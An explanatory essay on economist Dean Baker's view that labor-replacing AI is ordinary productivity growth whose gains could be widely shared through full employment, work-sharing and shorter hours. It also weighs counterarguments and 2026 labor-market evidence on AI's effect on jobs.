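# Dean Baker on AI, productivity and jobs: why he would welcome the gains if they are widely shared

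## Productivity, full employment and work-sharing: Baker's position from 2009 to 2018

Dean Baker, an American economist, regards artificial intelligence that replaces labor as another form of productivity growth. He would welcome it if policy kept people employed and most of them shared in the gains. He doubts that a very large boom is coming, but says people can work fewer hours if it does.

Baker co-founded the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a think tank in Washington, in 1999. Before that he taught at Bucknell University and worked at the Economic Policy Institute, according to his CEPR biography. He has long written Beat the Press, a blog on economic reporting. He was already advocating shorter working hours in 2009, as a response to the deep recession rather than to AI.

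Productivity is the value of what people produce in an hour of work, and productivity growth is its yearly percentage rise. Suppose a furniture firm's 100 workers make 4,000 chairs in a 40-hour week. If better machines cut the work needed for those chairs from 4,000 hours to 3,600, productivity rises by 11 percent. The firm can then dismiss ten workers, keep all 100 on a 36-hour week, or leave everyone on 40 hours and try to sell the 4,444 chairs they can now make.

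Nothing about the machines settles which of these happens. One firm may find buyers for its extra chairs by cutting the price, but if thousands of firms are in the same position, a lot depends on whether total spending grows as fast as the economy's capacity to produce. Steering total spending through interest rates, public spending and taxes, and with it employment and inflation, is the business of macroeconomic policy. Baker wants that policy to aim at full employment, a state in which nearly everyone who wants work can find it without a long wait. Baker and Bernstein (2013), in *Getting Back to Full Employment*, define it more strictly, as the level of employment at which extra demand creates no more jobs and goes into higher prices. (Jared Bernstein, the co-author, was then an economist at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities.)

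Nobody knows exactly which unemployment rate that is. The usual estimate at the time was 5.5 percent, but Baker and Bernstein (2014), in a brief also called *Getting Back to Full Employment*, cite research whose margin of error ran from below 4 percent to above 8. They worry most about policymakers setting the figure too high, because a slack labor market hurts the poor most. Each percentage point of unemployment above the estimated full-employment rate was associated with a 2.2 percent loss of real income for a family at the 20th percentile of income, and a 0.7 percent loss for one near the top. They acknowledge that these are simple correlations. They attribute the pattern to bargaining power, because employers who are short of workers have to bid for them. Baker relies on the same mechanism when he says that ordinary workers can share in the gains from new technology.

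### Two plans for a slump

In the autumn of 2009 the Congressional Budget Office expected unemployment to average 10.2 percent in 2010 and still 7.3 percent in 2012. Baker thought Congress would not pass another large stimulus, so he looked for something cheaper. In *Job Sharing*, Baker (2009) proposed a tax credit for employers who shortened hours without cutting pay. A firm could cut its workweek from 40 hours to 38, keep paying for 40, and claim the difference from the government, up to the lower of $3,000 a year per worker or 10 percent of the worker's compensation. Extra paid vacation would count too. Workers would have as much to spend as before, so demand would hold up, and the firm would need to hire people to cover the missing hours or would have less reason to lay anyone off.

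He estimated that the credit would create 1.3 to 2.7 million jobs, at a net cost of about $22,500 per job per year. Most of that range reflects his assumptions about take-up. The lower figure assumes that no firm with fewer than ten employees uses the credit, and that the rate rises to 30 percent among firms with 500 or more. For the higher figure, he doubled nearly all the rates. He also assumed that firms would replace every hour they cut, so that a 5 percent reduction for some 21 million workers would create 1.1 million jobs, with about 200,000 more from the extra spending. But a firm might find that its workers got nearly as much done in 38 hours. They would still gain two hours a week, but the government would be paying mostly for leisure, with few new jobs created.

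Two years later, in *Work Sharing*, Baker (2011) turned to the existing American unemployment insurance system. It ordinarily pays a laid-off worker about half her wage, but nothing if her employer cuts everyone's hours instead, so it favors layoffs. Baker wanted to reverse this. Work-sharing means cutting hours per person instead of jobs, so that a given amount of work is spread over more people. Short-time compensation is the insurance payment that goes with it. A worker whose hours are cut by 20 percent receives 20 percent of the benefit she would get if she were laid off.

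Twenty-one states already offered work-sharing, but hardly anyone used it. At their height in 2009, the programs covered only some 153,000 people, or about one in every thousand on American payrolls. Baker blamed a lack of publicity and rules that mostly dated from the late 1970s or early 1980s. An employer usually had to file a schedule of reduced hours for specific workers and could not easily move people around afterwards. Each worker had to claim separately, and weeks on short time reduced the benefits she could draw if the firm later laid her off. Baker proposed paying employers directly, at 25 to 30 percent above the ordinary benefit, and letting them change the schedule as demand changed. He estimated the additional cost at roughly $4,500 per job saved.

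His estimate of 1.0 to 2.1 million jobs again rests on an assumption, here that firms would keep 10 to 20 percent of the workers they would otherwise have dismissed, for six months on average. He wrote that there was not much basis for predicting take-up, and his own figures suggest that even 10 percent would be hard to reach. Firms with more than 50 employees accounted for only 36 percent of job losses in early 2010. If only those firms could use the program, they would have to use it for nearly 28 percent of their threatened jobs to reach 10 percent overall.

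Baker noted in *Work Sharing Should Be Part of the President's Job Program* that both ideas had found sponsors in Congress. A 2012 law had the federal government temporarily cover the cost of the state programs. Baker and Bernstein found that the response was limited and that state governments did little to tell employers the programs existed.

In the 2011 report, Baker wrote that raising output "may in principle be the more desirable route" out of a recession than shortening hours, because an economy running below its potential wastes so much. But he thought that route was politically blocked. Baker (2011) made the same argument in *Shorter Weeks, Longer Vacations*, where he wrote that neither larger deficits nor a much cheaper dollar was likely, which left work-sharing as the remaining option. The Levy Institute's *The Answer to the Unemployment Problem Is More Jobs* supports shorter weeks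 as a way to humanize work but proposes more jobs as the remedy for unemployment. The two sides largely agree on the economics and differ mainly over what a government could be persuaded to do.

In the 2011 report, Baker also cautioned that legislating shorter work time "can be seen as misguided" when an economy is already at full employment, because it can add to inflation and distort the economy. With no idle workers to take up the hours, output falls. If pay stays the same, people have the same money to spend on fewer goods.

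### Kurzarbeit and the German record

Baker's model was Germany's version of short-time compensation, called Kurzarbeit. In a June 2018 talk to a conference of work and family researchers, Baker (2018) gave an example in percentages, converted here to euros. A worker earns €1,000 a week, and her employer cuts her hours by 40 percent. At her hourly rate, she would lose €400. The government replaces 40 percent of that loss, or €160, and the employer replaces another €160. She ends up with €920, which is 8 percent less than before, for 60 percent of her old hours. The employer now pays €760 for those hours, about a quarter more per hour than before. In return, the firm keeps a trained worker who can go back to full time as soon as orders recover.

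In a 2010 article, republished by ZNetwork, Baker had described the standard German formula differently. In that version, hours fall by 20 percent, the government covers 12 percent of the worker's pay, the employer covers 4 percent, and the worker loses the remaining 4 percent. The worker bears a fifth of the loss in both versions, but the government covers 60 percent of it in the 2010 version and 40 percent in the other. Both are safer to read as illustrations than as a guide to German law.

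According to the 2018 talk, German output fell by more than 7 percent between its 2008 peak and its 2009 trough, against just over 4 percent in the United States. Yet German unemployment edged down from 7.7 to 7.5 percent, while the American rate rose from 4.7 percent before the recession to a peak of 10.0 percent. Boeri and Bruecker (2011), in *Short-Time Work Benefits Revisited*, give similar falls in output, 6.6 percent for Germany and 4.1 percent for the United States. They also found that shorter hours per worker made up 36 percent of the drop in total hours in the United States and 117 percent in Germany. The German figure exceeds 100 percent because the number of people in work rose while total hours fell.

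In a September 2009 report, which DW covered in *Germany's next export?* (2009), the OECD credited Germany's Kurzarbeit (short-time work) program with saving nearly 500,000 jobs. But it later attributed only 25 percent of the German reduction in hours to the formal program, as Baker reported in *Work Sharing*. It attributed 40 percent to agreements between employers and unions or works councils, 20 percent to reduced overtime, and 20 percent to hours accounts, in which workers bank extra time when business is good and take it back later. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent.) According to the IAB, a German employment research institute, the number of short-time workers rose from 101,000 to almost 1.2 million between 2008 and 2009, and the hours they lost rose by about 490 million. Outside the program, overtime fell by 367 million hours over the same period without a subsidy.

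Boeri and Bruecker concluded that short-time work saved jobs in the recession, but across countries it saved fewer than the full-time equivalents governments paid for, so some of the money went to jobs that would have survived anyway. Evidence from individual German firms was more favorable. Boeri and Bruecker also warned that the policy would be hard to adopt elsewhere, because employers' interest in it depends on how hard it is to dismiss people and on how wage bargaining works. *Explaining the German Employment Miracle in the Great Recession* similarly argues that Germany's newer tools for adjusting hours could only have developed within its system of organized employers and unions. Baker conceded much of this in 2011. Collective agreements covered about 43 percent of German workers and 13 percent of Americans, and German firms generally had to negotiate layoffs. An American employer who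 can dismiss staff at will has much less reason to use short-time work.

In the 2018 talk, Baker said that 0.22 percent of American workers were on work-sharing in 2009, compared with more than 3 percent in Germany and Italy. He took the American figure from Katharine Abraham and Susan Houseman's proposal for The Hamilton Project. It covers only the states that had programs, so the national rate was even lower. Abraham and Houseman calculated that work-sharing saved at most about 22,000 full-time jobs that year, out of roughly 8 million lost in the recession. At German or Italian rates of use, it would have saved nearly a million. Rhode Island offers some support for Baker's view that ignorance of the programs was a large part of the problem. Its rules were ordinary, but officials there promoted the program hard and contacted employers who were making layoffs. If every state had matched Rhode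 Island's rate of use, work-sharing would have saved about 220,000 jobs, ten times the actual number but less than a quarter of the number at German rates.

### From recessions to robots

None of these early proposals concerned AI. As late as the summer of 2012, Baker argued in *Leisure Beats Unemployment* that shorter hours could deal with unemployment as effectively as more demand could, without mentioning robots.

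In their 2013 book, after describing Kurzarbeit, Baker and Bernstein turn to news stories about machines and artificial intelligence wiping out jobs, and ask why a reduced need for labor should worry anyone. They imagine an economy that could produce $20 trillion in goods and services. In a slump, people spend too little, so the economy produces less than that, and the missing output and income are lost. With better technology, it produces the full $20 trillion in fewer hours. Someone without a job might not notice the difference, but in the second case the country is no poorer than before. If workers take some of the gain as time off, the supply of labor shrinks along with the need for it.

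When productivity rises, a firm can afford to pay the same weekly wage for a shorter week out of its own revenue. In the plans of 2009 and 2011, the government had to make up lost wages because a recession produces no extra output to pay them from. But firms may not pass on the gains. Baker and Bernstein make their conclusion conditional on workers sharing in them, and they note that after 1980 the gains went increasingly to people at the top. They hope for a virtuous circle in which shorter hours keep labor scarce and scarce labor gives workers the power to claim their share. That is plausible once the process is under way, but it is less clear how workers would start it in an economy that already had many people out of work. Baker and Bernstein also grant that work-sharing in a downturn is more a way to cope with the lack of full employment than a way to promote it.

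Baker returned to the theme repeatedly in his columns. Baker (2014) wrote that robots are part of the centuries-old story of productivity growth, which can bring higher pay or more leisure, and that if their owners grow very rich, it will be because governments grant them strong patents. In *The Future of Work*, an essay on the same fears about robots, he called full-employment policy the key to sharing the gains and warned that without it they might go overwhelmingly to corporations and a small group of well-placed workers. By 2016, in *Less Work, More Leisure*, he wanted the next administration to make shorter work time a major focus. That June, he linked shorter hours to automation in the title of *Shorter Workweeks Will Defeat the Robots* (2016). He still based much of the case on slack in the labor market. Unemployment was down to 5 percent, but he counted 2.5 million people of prime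 working age who had given up looking for a job.

The argument was about five years old when Baker gave the 2018 talk. He called the debate over robots and mass unemployment "otherworldly". If machines were replacing workers in large numbers, output per hour should have been rising rapidly, but it had grown by just over 1 percent a year for twelve years, compared with close to 3 percent between 1995 and 2005. Official projections were for the slow growth to continue indefinitely. Those projections are weaker support than the record because, as Baker had pointed out in his essay, economists are terrible at predicting turns in productivity, and very few foresaw the 1995 upturn. He used that history to argue against forecasts of a boom, but it is an equally good reason to doubt forecasts of continued slow growth.

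Baker said in the talk that if productivity growth picked up and robots and AI began to displace large numbers of workers, an obvious solution would be to shorten the work year. The average worker put in about 1,800 hours a year in the United States and 1,400 in Germany. Baker argued that by moving toward the hours of other wealthy countries, the United States should be able to absorb even very rapid productivity gains without mass unemployment. He did not say how rapid those gains could be, or how quickly hours would have to fall to keep up.

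## What AI job loss would mean for growth, prices and pay: the argument from 2023

On May 1, 2023, the New York Times profiled Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google. One of his worries was that chatbots might go from helping paralegals, personal assistants and translators to replacing them. Baker replied the same day in CEPR's *Google AI Expert Warns of Massive Uptick in Productivity Growth* (2023). He thought that if Hinton was right, productivity growth was about to soar, which "would be great news" for a country worried about inflation and the cost of Social Security, the federal pension program. In June, after the Times asked how many jobs AI would affect, CEPR (2023) published his longer answer, *AI, Job Loss, and Productivity Growth*. He has repeated the argument many times since.

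### Job loss as productivity growth

Baker had already argued that if robots replace many workers and output holds up, output per hour must rise fast. He applies the same argument to AI, including to the milder prediction that it will only assist people. In CEPR's *When AI Assists Workers, It Is Displacing Them* (2023), he imagined lawyers who could do their work in half the time. Half as many lawyers would then be enough unless clients wanted more legal work, though he granted that people might sue more often.

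In the June post, Baker discussed a 2013 estimate by Oxford researchers, quoted in the Times, that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk of automation over "perhaps a decade or two". If AI eliminated all of them in twenty years and GDP stayed the same, productivity would grow about as fast as it did in the postwar boom, when it rose 3.0 percent a year and jobs were plentiful.

Baker's arithmetic is right. If 53 percent of the hours produce the same output, output per hour rises by 89 percent (1 ÷ 0.53 = 1.89), or 3.2 percent a year over twenty years. But the Oxford range began at ten years, and over ten years the rate is 6.6 percent a year, more than double the postwar pace. If AI took 90 percent of the work in twenty years, output per hour would have to rise tenfold, or 12.2 percent a year. The postwar boom is therefore a good precedent for Baker's example, but a poor one for the more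 extreme predictions he is answering.

Output per hour grew by 3 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, so by the end of that period Americans could have produced everything they made in 1947 in less than half the hours. They produced much more instead. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) compared productivity growth with unemployment over the business cycles since 1948. In the cycle that began in 1948, productivity grew by 4.1 percent a year and unemployment averaged 4.2 percent. In the one that began in 1973, the figures were 1.2 and 6.7 percent. If anything, faster productivity growth has gone with lower unemployment. But the comparison covers only a dozen cycles, and productivity didn't grow by as much as 5 percent a year in any of them.

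The rate of productivity growth between 1947 and 1973 depends on the measure, and Baker has used two figures without naming a measure for either. He wrote "close to 3.0 percent" in June 2023 and has mostly kept to 3.0. But in a May article for Common Dreams, Baker (2026) gave 2.4 percent. He compared that with the Congressional Budget Office's projection of 1.5 percent for the next decade, so it probably comes from the budget office's figures for the whole economy. The higher figure fits output per hour in nonfarm business, which grew by an average of about 3.1 percent a year from late 1948 to late 1973 in EPI's figures. *The Coming AI Productivity Disappointment*, from the Coalition for Prosperous America, cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics figure of 2.7 percent for 1947–73.

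The difference matters when Baker compares a forecast on one measure with history on the other. Baker (2026), in *The Democrats Are Back and the Deficit Hawks Are Singing*, added a percentage point to the budget office's 1.5 percent forecast and called the result, 2.5 percent, considerably less than the postwar 3.0 percent. If the comparable postwar figure is 2.4 percent, Baker's 2.5 percent would be slightly faster than the postwar boom.

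### Spending, prices and wages

Baker held GDP constant to calculate the productivity figure. If GDP really stayed constant and hours per worker did not change, 47 percent of workers would have no job. For everyone to stay employed at their old hours, GDP would have to be 89 percent higher after twenty years. In the June post, Baker says that employment could stay high if the economy grew as it did after the war, and that whether it does is "a policy choice not an issue determined by technology".

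EPI explains the condition with a hotel that has rooms and staff for 50 parties. If only 45 arrive, some of the staff have nothing to do. Better technology gives the hotel more capacity but does not bring in guests. In the economy as a whole, macroeconomic policy has to raise demand. In an undated post on automation, Baker adds that the government could simply send out checks. EPI's best evidence that raising demand works is the fall in unemployment from 6.7 percent in December 2020 to below 4 percent by the end of 2021, after two large relief packages.

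But that was a recovery from a slump. A long AI boom would require spending to rise year after year, which is harder if the new income goes to people who save most of it. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, warn that if all the gains went to wealthy owners of capital, demand might fall short permanently, not only in recessions. So one of Baker's two conditions, full employment, is harder to maintain if the other, shared gains, is not met.

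Enough total spending also doesn't guarantee good jobs for the people AI displaces. Dynan and colleagues cite research on telephone operators, who tended to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work ten years after mechanical switching arrived. Baker concedes that new technology can put specific jobs at risk, but says workers as a group have no reason to fear it.

Inflation is what usually stops governments from stimulating spending, and fast productivity growth helps keep it down. In *AI, Guaranteed Income, and the “Which Way Is Up?” Problem*, an undated post written after 2022, Baker gives the rule of thumb that inflation is roughly wage growth minus productivity growth. If a worker's pay rises by 7 percent and she produces 5 percent more per hour, her employer's wage cost per unit of output rises by only about 2 percent. If the employer passes on only that increase, prices rise by 2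 percent, which is the target of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Baker notes that wages did not grow by 7 percent even at the peak of 2021–22. With productivity growing at 5 percent, the Fed could tolerate a labor market that tight.

The rule assumes that profit margins stay the same. Suppose wages rose by only 4 percent while prices still rose by 2 percent. Firms would keep the difference, and the labor share (the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits) would fall from 60 percent to a little over 58 percent in one year. The rule gives the raise workers could get without extra inflation, but they would still have to win it. Baker answered in May 2023 that prices have generally followed costs.

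Companies are building data centers now, before most of the promised gains arrive, so this investment adds to demand before it adds much to supply. Baker (2026), in *France's Debt Problem is an AI Problem*, accepts that it is the main cause of the recent worldwide rise in interest rates.

### Can one fear a boom and a debt crisis at once?

Baker thinks many prominent people hold contradictory fears. If AI is about to take the jobs, the country does not need more births or more immigrants to fill them. When the Washington Post ran a column about America's shrinking population, Baker (2026) complained in *It’s Running Out of Workers Day at the Washington Post!* that nobody had explained why the people worried about running out of jobs were wrong. He sees a similar contradiction in fears about public debt, because faster productivity growth means a larger economy, which makes the same debt less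 of a burden. Baker (2026) names Elon Musk in *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang* as someone who forecasts both unimagined wealth and national bankruptcy.

This is fair to anyone who predicts both for the same years, but less fair to someone who doesn't know which is coming and worries about each, or who expects shortages in some jobs and surpluses in others, such as too few nurses and too many translators.

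In the November 2026 post, Baker compares the effects of faster productivity growth and lower government debt. An extra percentage point of productivity growth raises GDP in 2036 from $35.9 trillion to $39.5 trillion, in 2026 dollars. Cutting the deficit by $1 trillion every year until then would save about $400 billion in annual interest, a ninth of the extra output. *The AI Bubble and Government Debt* (Baker 2026)-gave GDP figures of $38.8 and $42.8 trillion, a similar gap. Baker admits he is being "a bit fast and loose" because he leaves out the extra tax revenue. The comparison also makes his case look stronger than it is, because the extra $3.6 trillion is national income, and the government can pay interest only out of what it collects.

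The Congressional Budget Office projects that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. Dynan and colleagues estimate that if total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labor and capital) grew half a percentage point a year faster, debt in 2056 would be 39 points lower, which is about half of the projected rise. Very little of this comes from higher revenue relative to GDP. About 30 of the 39 points come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy, partly because Social Security raises the benefits of people already retired only in line with prices. Congress might well decide to let retirees and public services share in the gains, and then much of the improvement would disappear.

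A full extra percentage point of growth, closer to Baker's example, would reduce debt more, but how much depends on who earns the extra income. If it went to the top fifth of households as a mixture of wages and capital income, debt as a share of GDP would end up 94 points lower than projected, below today's level. If it all went to capital, debt would be 49 points lower than projected but would still reach about 126 percent of GDP. The results differ because Dynan and colleagues assume that the government takes 25.9 percent of the mixed income in tax and only 15 percent of the capital income.

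Wolfers (2026), in *Could the AI Boom Solve America's Debt Problem?*, is even more pessimistic. He calculates that, with current debt and deficits, the economy would have to grow by roughly 6 percent a year after inflation to make the debt sustainable, and says a rise from 2 to 3 percent would not be enough. Baker had written that even 3.0 percent productivity growth over a decade would make the debt look inconsequential. On these estimates, the contradiction is real for people who expect an enormous boom whose gains the government can tax, but much weaker if the boom is the size Baker uses as an illustration.

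Social Security depends even more on who earns the money, because its revenue comes mainly from a tax on wages. Baker says the projected shortfall would vanish if average wages rose anywhere near as fast as productivity. But the tax applies only to earnings up to a cap, so the program would collect little extra if the average rose mainly because executives and star engineers earned far more. Closing the shortfall therefore also depends on wage growth for middle earners.

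Someone who expects AI to shift income from workers to owners can therefore fear both an AI boom and a shortfall in public finances without contradiction. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) make the general argument that taxes on labor may erode just when governments most need money to redistribute.

### Who would get the gains

Baker argues that inequality comes from the rules governments write about who gains from a technology, although the winners attribute it to the technology itself. His favorite example is Bill Gates, who in his view grew rich because the state punishes people for copying Microsoft's software. He estimates that patents and copyrights transfer more than $1 trillion a year to the people who benefit from them. He accepts that they encourage innovation, but says the government could pay for the work directly. The government gave Moderna roughly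 $1 billion to develop and test a Covid vaccine, then let the company keep control of the product, which created five billionaires. In May 2023 he called it "almost impossible to imagine" that AI would increase inequality in a world without patents, copyrights and enforceable nondisclosure agreements.

In Baker's account, who gains from AI also depends on professional licensing. In the June 2023 post he imagines a medical technician who enters a patient's test results into a freely available AI system and gets a diagnosis. She might earn less than a third of a doctor's pay. Patients would get most of their care from her, insurers would pay out less, and employers would have less reason to take rising premiums out of wages. But doctors could lobby for rules that forbid anyone without a medical degree to diagnose with AI. Baker points out that American doctors already benefit from rules that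 keep well-trained foreign doctors from practicing in the United States.

The example fits his view at the time that most of the gains since about 1980 had gone to highly paid workers, including executives, financiers and doctors, rather than to corporate profits. In the undated post on automation he divides the period differently. He says the gains from 1980 to 2010 went mainly to the best-paid workers, while pay in the middle and at the bottom barely kept up with prices. Over the last two decades, he says, income has also shifted from wages to profits, and ordinary workers' pay has risen, though more slowly than productivity. Cheaper doctors would do little to reduce profits, which by September 2026 he said were reaching record shares of GDP.

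His list of remedies that month focuses more on bargaining between employers and workers. Baker (2026), in *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, calls unions the key institution. They represented about a third of private-sector workers in the 1950s and 1960s and represent just over 6 percent now. He blames the decline on the law, chiefly the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which made it harder for unions to collect fees from everyone they represent, and on the trivial penalties for firing organizers. Canada has a similar economy, but its unions have declined far less. Baker would copy its rule that sends a new union and an employer to arbitration if they can't agree on a first contract. He would also shorten working hours and end several policies that he thinks redistribute income upward: longer and stronger patents and copyrights, bankruptcy laws that favor private equity firms, and special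 legal protections for the largest social media platforms.

The minimum wage rose roughly in step with productivity until 1968, and if it had continued to do so it would now be close to $28 an hour. Baker notes that unemployment was under 4 percent in 1968, so the earlier increases evidently did not destroy jobs on a large scale. But the 1968 minimum was well below the median wage, while $28 is more than the median worker earns today. A $28 minimum would require raises for more than half the workforce, which goes far beyond what the earlier increases did.

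### If AI can do almost everything

The technician in Baker's example has a job because someone still has to run the tests and enter the results. If a machine could do that too, diagnosis would still be cheap, but she would lose her wages. This is the most serious objection to Baker's position, and he can't answer it by appealing to full employment.

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has developed this argument furthest. In his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, he explains that for most of history land was scarce and people were disposable. Human labor became valuable when the Industrial Revolution made it the bottleneck, but it would stop being scarce if machines could reproduce it.

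Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate how wages would change on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do every task people do. They treat production as a collection of tasks of varying complexity, which machines take over as they improve. Automation lowers wages by crowding people into the remaining tasks, while investment raises wages because more machines make those tasks more valuable. When automation is slow, output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages rise with it. When machines can do every task within twenty years, wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete, while growth climbs to 18 percent a year. When it takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. The model has no unemployment, because wages adjust until everyone has work. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges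 for the Age of AI*, adds that wages may fall even if some tasks always remain for people, provided automation outpaces investment.

Pay can rise even as labor's share of income falls. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) compares growth of 5 percent a year with AI to 2 percent without it. After ten years the faster economy is 34 percent larger, so labor's share could drop from 60 percent to about 45 percent before workers as a group earned less than they would have without AI. The historical evidence so far supports this argument. According to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), the decline in the labor share accounted for 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, and further automation should still raise wages in all twelve countries studied. But the same research implies that beyond some point, more automation lowers wages.

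Averages can also hide large losses. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), pay rises faster than GDP for people whose skills complement AI. People who compete with AI can charge no more than it costs for the same work, so their pay falls as AI improves, even while total output rises.

Baker and EPI reply that bargaining power matters more than technology. EPI argues that economists who blame technology for inequality usually assume a competitive labor market, in which supply and demand set a single wage. In practice, changing jobs takes time and money, so employers can pay workers less than their work is worth to the employer. Wages can therefore vary within a range under the same technology, depending on unions, minimum wages and low unemployment. The record since 1980 supports this fairly well. The pay gap between college graduates and other workers has hardly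 changed since 2010, although computers kept spreading. In the late 1990s, when the internet arrived and productivity grew faster, unemployment was low and ordinary workers got healthy raises.

But all of that happened while employers still needed the workers. An employer will not keep paying a worker more than it costs to replace her, and once AI can do her job, the price of AI sets that limit. Bargaining power can raise pay toward the limit, but in Korinek's models the limit itself falls. In that situation, a $28 minimum wage might only speed up the replacement. EPI accepts that AI could be the technology that finally hurts most workers, but sees no evidence of it yet.

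Weaker patents would still help by making AI services cheaper for everyone, but even abolishing patents would not change who owns the chips, data centers and power stations. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that everyone has one brain, while ownership of capital is highly concentrated, so by default a small group would capture most of the gains. In November 2026 Baker conceded in passing that distribution "is another question", and that in a much larger economy "Elon Musk may have all the money".

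One of Baker's proposals would give the public part of that money. In the same post, he suggests replacing the corporate income tax with a requirement that companies give the government non-voting shares, equal to 25 percent of the total if the intended tax rate is 25 percent. The government would receive the same dividends and buybacks as other shareholders. He presents this as a way to stop tax avoidance and does not list it among his ways of sharing an AI boom, but it would give the public a fixed portion of these payouts however small the labor share became.

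## Baker's doubts about predictions of mass unemployment, and the evidence of 2026

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen cite this prediction in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) as part of a debate that had gone beyond the evidence. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), omits the words "entry-level" and gives a broader version of Amodei's warning, in which half of white-collar jobs are lost and unemployment reaches 20 percent.

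Bill Gates's warnings about AI and jobs made news in late August 2026. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, quote him as writing that he was "especially worried about young people", who would find fewer entry-level openings. Baker (2026) replied on September 8 in his *On the Money* column that he found it exasperating to see Gates and Elon Musk struggle with the consequences of a boom "that may never occur". He wrote that they apparently believe rapid productivity growth always pushes workers out of their jobs, which is a much broader claim than Gates's sentence about young people.

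### What the forecasters expect

In *The GOP Wants to Put Workers Under AI's Thumb*, Baker says hardly any major forecaster projects a productivity boom large enough to cause mass unemployment. The Congressional Budget Office projects productivity growth of 1.5 percent a year, slightly faster than the 1.3 percent of 2005 to 2025 but slower than the 2.0 percent of the 1990s. At that rate, output per hour would be 16 percent higher after ten years, compared with 34 percent higher at 3 percent annual growth, which Baker says would be "quite impressive".

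In another post that September, Baker added that economists who had studied AI carefully found only moderate effects. They expected it to raise productivity, but by less than the technology boom of 1995 to 2005 did. He linked to a post from the investment firm Apollo on the "J-curve", the idea that measured productivity can dip while firms reorganize around a new technology and rise later. If that idea is right, we should see small gains in the early years whether or not a boom is coming.

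Baker points out that the budget office tries to keep its forecasts near the center of professional forecasts. He offers this as a reason to take its number seriously, and it does show that he hasn't picked an outlier. But it also means the office's agreement with other forecasters adds little independent evidence. If most of them miss a turning point, as they did in 1995, the office will probably miss it too.

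The forecast also conflicts less with Amodei's prediction than it seems to. A chart in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) shows about 32 million white-collar jobs in the US. If a quarter of them are entry-level, losing half of those would remove 4 million jobs, or 2.5 percent of total employment. If output stayed the same, this would add about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth over five years, enough to raise it from 1.5 percent to the pace of the 1990s. Losing half of *all* white-collar jobs would add about two points a year, which no mainstream forecast includes. Baker's argument from the forecasts therefore works only against a prediction of losses on that larger scale. Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear, with terrible results for new graduates, and national productivity growth would still look fairly ordinary.

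### The November jobs report

Baker also looks for job losses in the industries where AI should cause them first. On December 4, Baker (2026) reviewed the November 2026 figures in *Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report* and found "very limited evidence" of an effect.

| Sector | Jobs, November | Jobs, past year | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, scientific and technical services | +14,700 | +103,600 | +1.0% |
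| Insurance | −1,400 | −77,200 | −2.6% |
| Publishing | +2,600 | −14,500 | −1.6% |
| Motion pictures | +1,700 | −15,900 | −4.9% |

Baker thinks insurance is the only major sector where substantial job loss from AI is plausible. He says mergers have also reduced employment in publishing and film. Employment in professional services is his best evidence, because AI can do part of the work of the sector's many lawyers, consultants and programmers. It grew by 1.0 percent in a year when, by his October estimate, total employment was growing by roughly 0.2 percent.

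The economy as a whole lost 6,000 jobs in November. Baker thinks the usual gain is now only 30,000 to 60,000 a month because net immigration has fallen to almost zero, so he calls the loss disappointing but not catastrophic. He also warns that later revisions can change any single month's figures. The November gains in film and publishing could also be revised, so the yearly figures are more reliable.

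Unemployment among college graduates fell to 2.4 percent, the lowest since January 2025. The share of graduates with a job was still 1.3 percentage points lower than two years earlier, which Baker attributes mostly to baby boomers retiring. But most of the people in these figures finished college years ago, and Amodei and Gates worried about those just starting out. SIEPR gives an unemployment rate of 5.6 percent for recent graduates in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years.

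Economists at the Federal Reserve Board broadly share Baker's view of the present. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a staff paper they mostly completed in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) describe AI's effects on the labor market so far as small and somewhat mixed. They also find only small effects on national productivity, and think the recent pickup in its growth mostly began before generative AI could have caused it. But they consider large and lasting productivity effects likely, and expect most of the transition to come later. The paper is evidence against the claim that AI is already causing mass job loss, but it does not support Baker's doubts about a boom.

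SIEPR compares occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of their work AI could do. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. If AI were the main reason for the softer labor market, unemployment should have risen clearly more in the most exposed group.

### Young workers and missing jobs

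The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the payroll company ADP, which serves roughly one in six American workers, according to Fortune (2026). Its records include age and occupation, and they cover enough people to study small groups better than the government's monthly household survey can. An August update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI with people of the same age in the other three-fifths. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment fell by about 11 percent in the first group and grew by about 10 percent in the second. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other group, compared with a gap of 15 percent a year earlier.

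Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where AI mostly assists workers.

About half of the 19 percent gap comes from growth in the comparison group, so the figure is not a count of lost jobs. When someone who can't find work as a programmer takes a job in a less exposed occupation, employment falls in one group and rises in the other, and both changes widen the gap. She is still employed, though she may well be earning less or not using what she studied.

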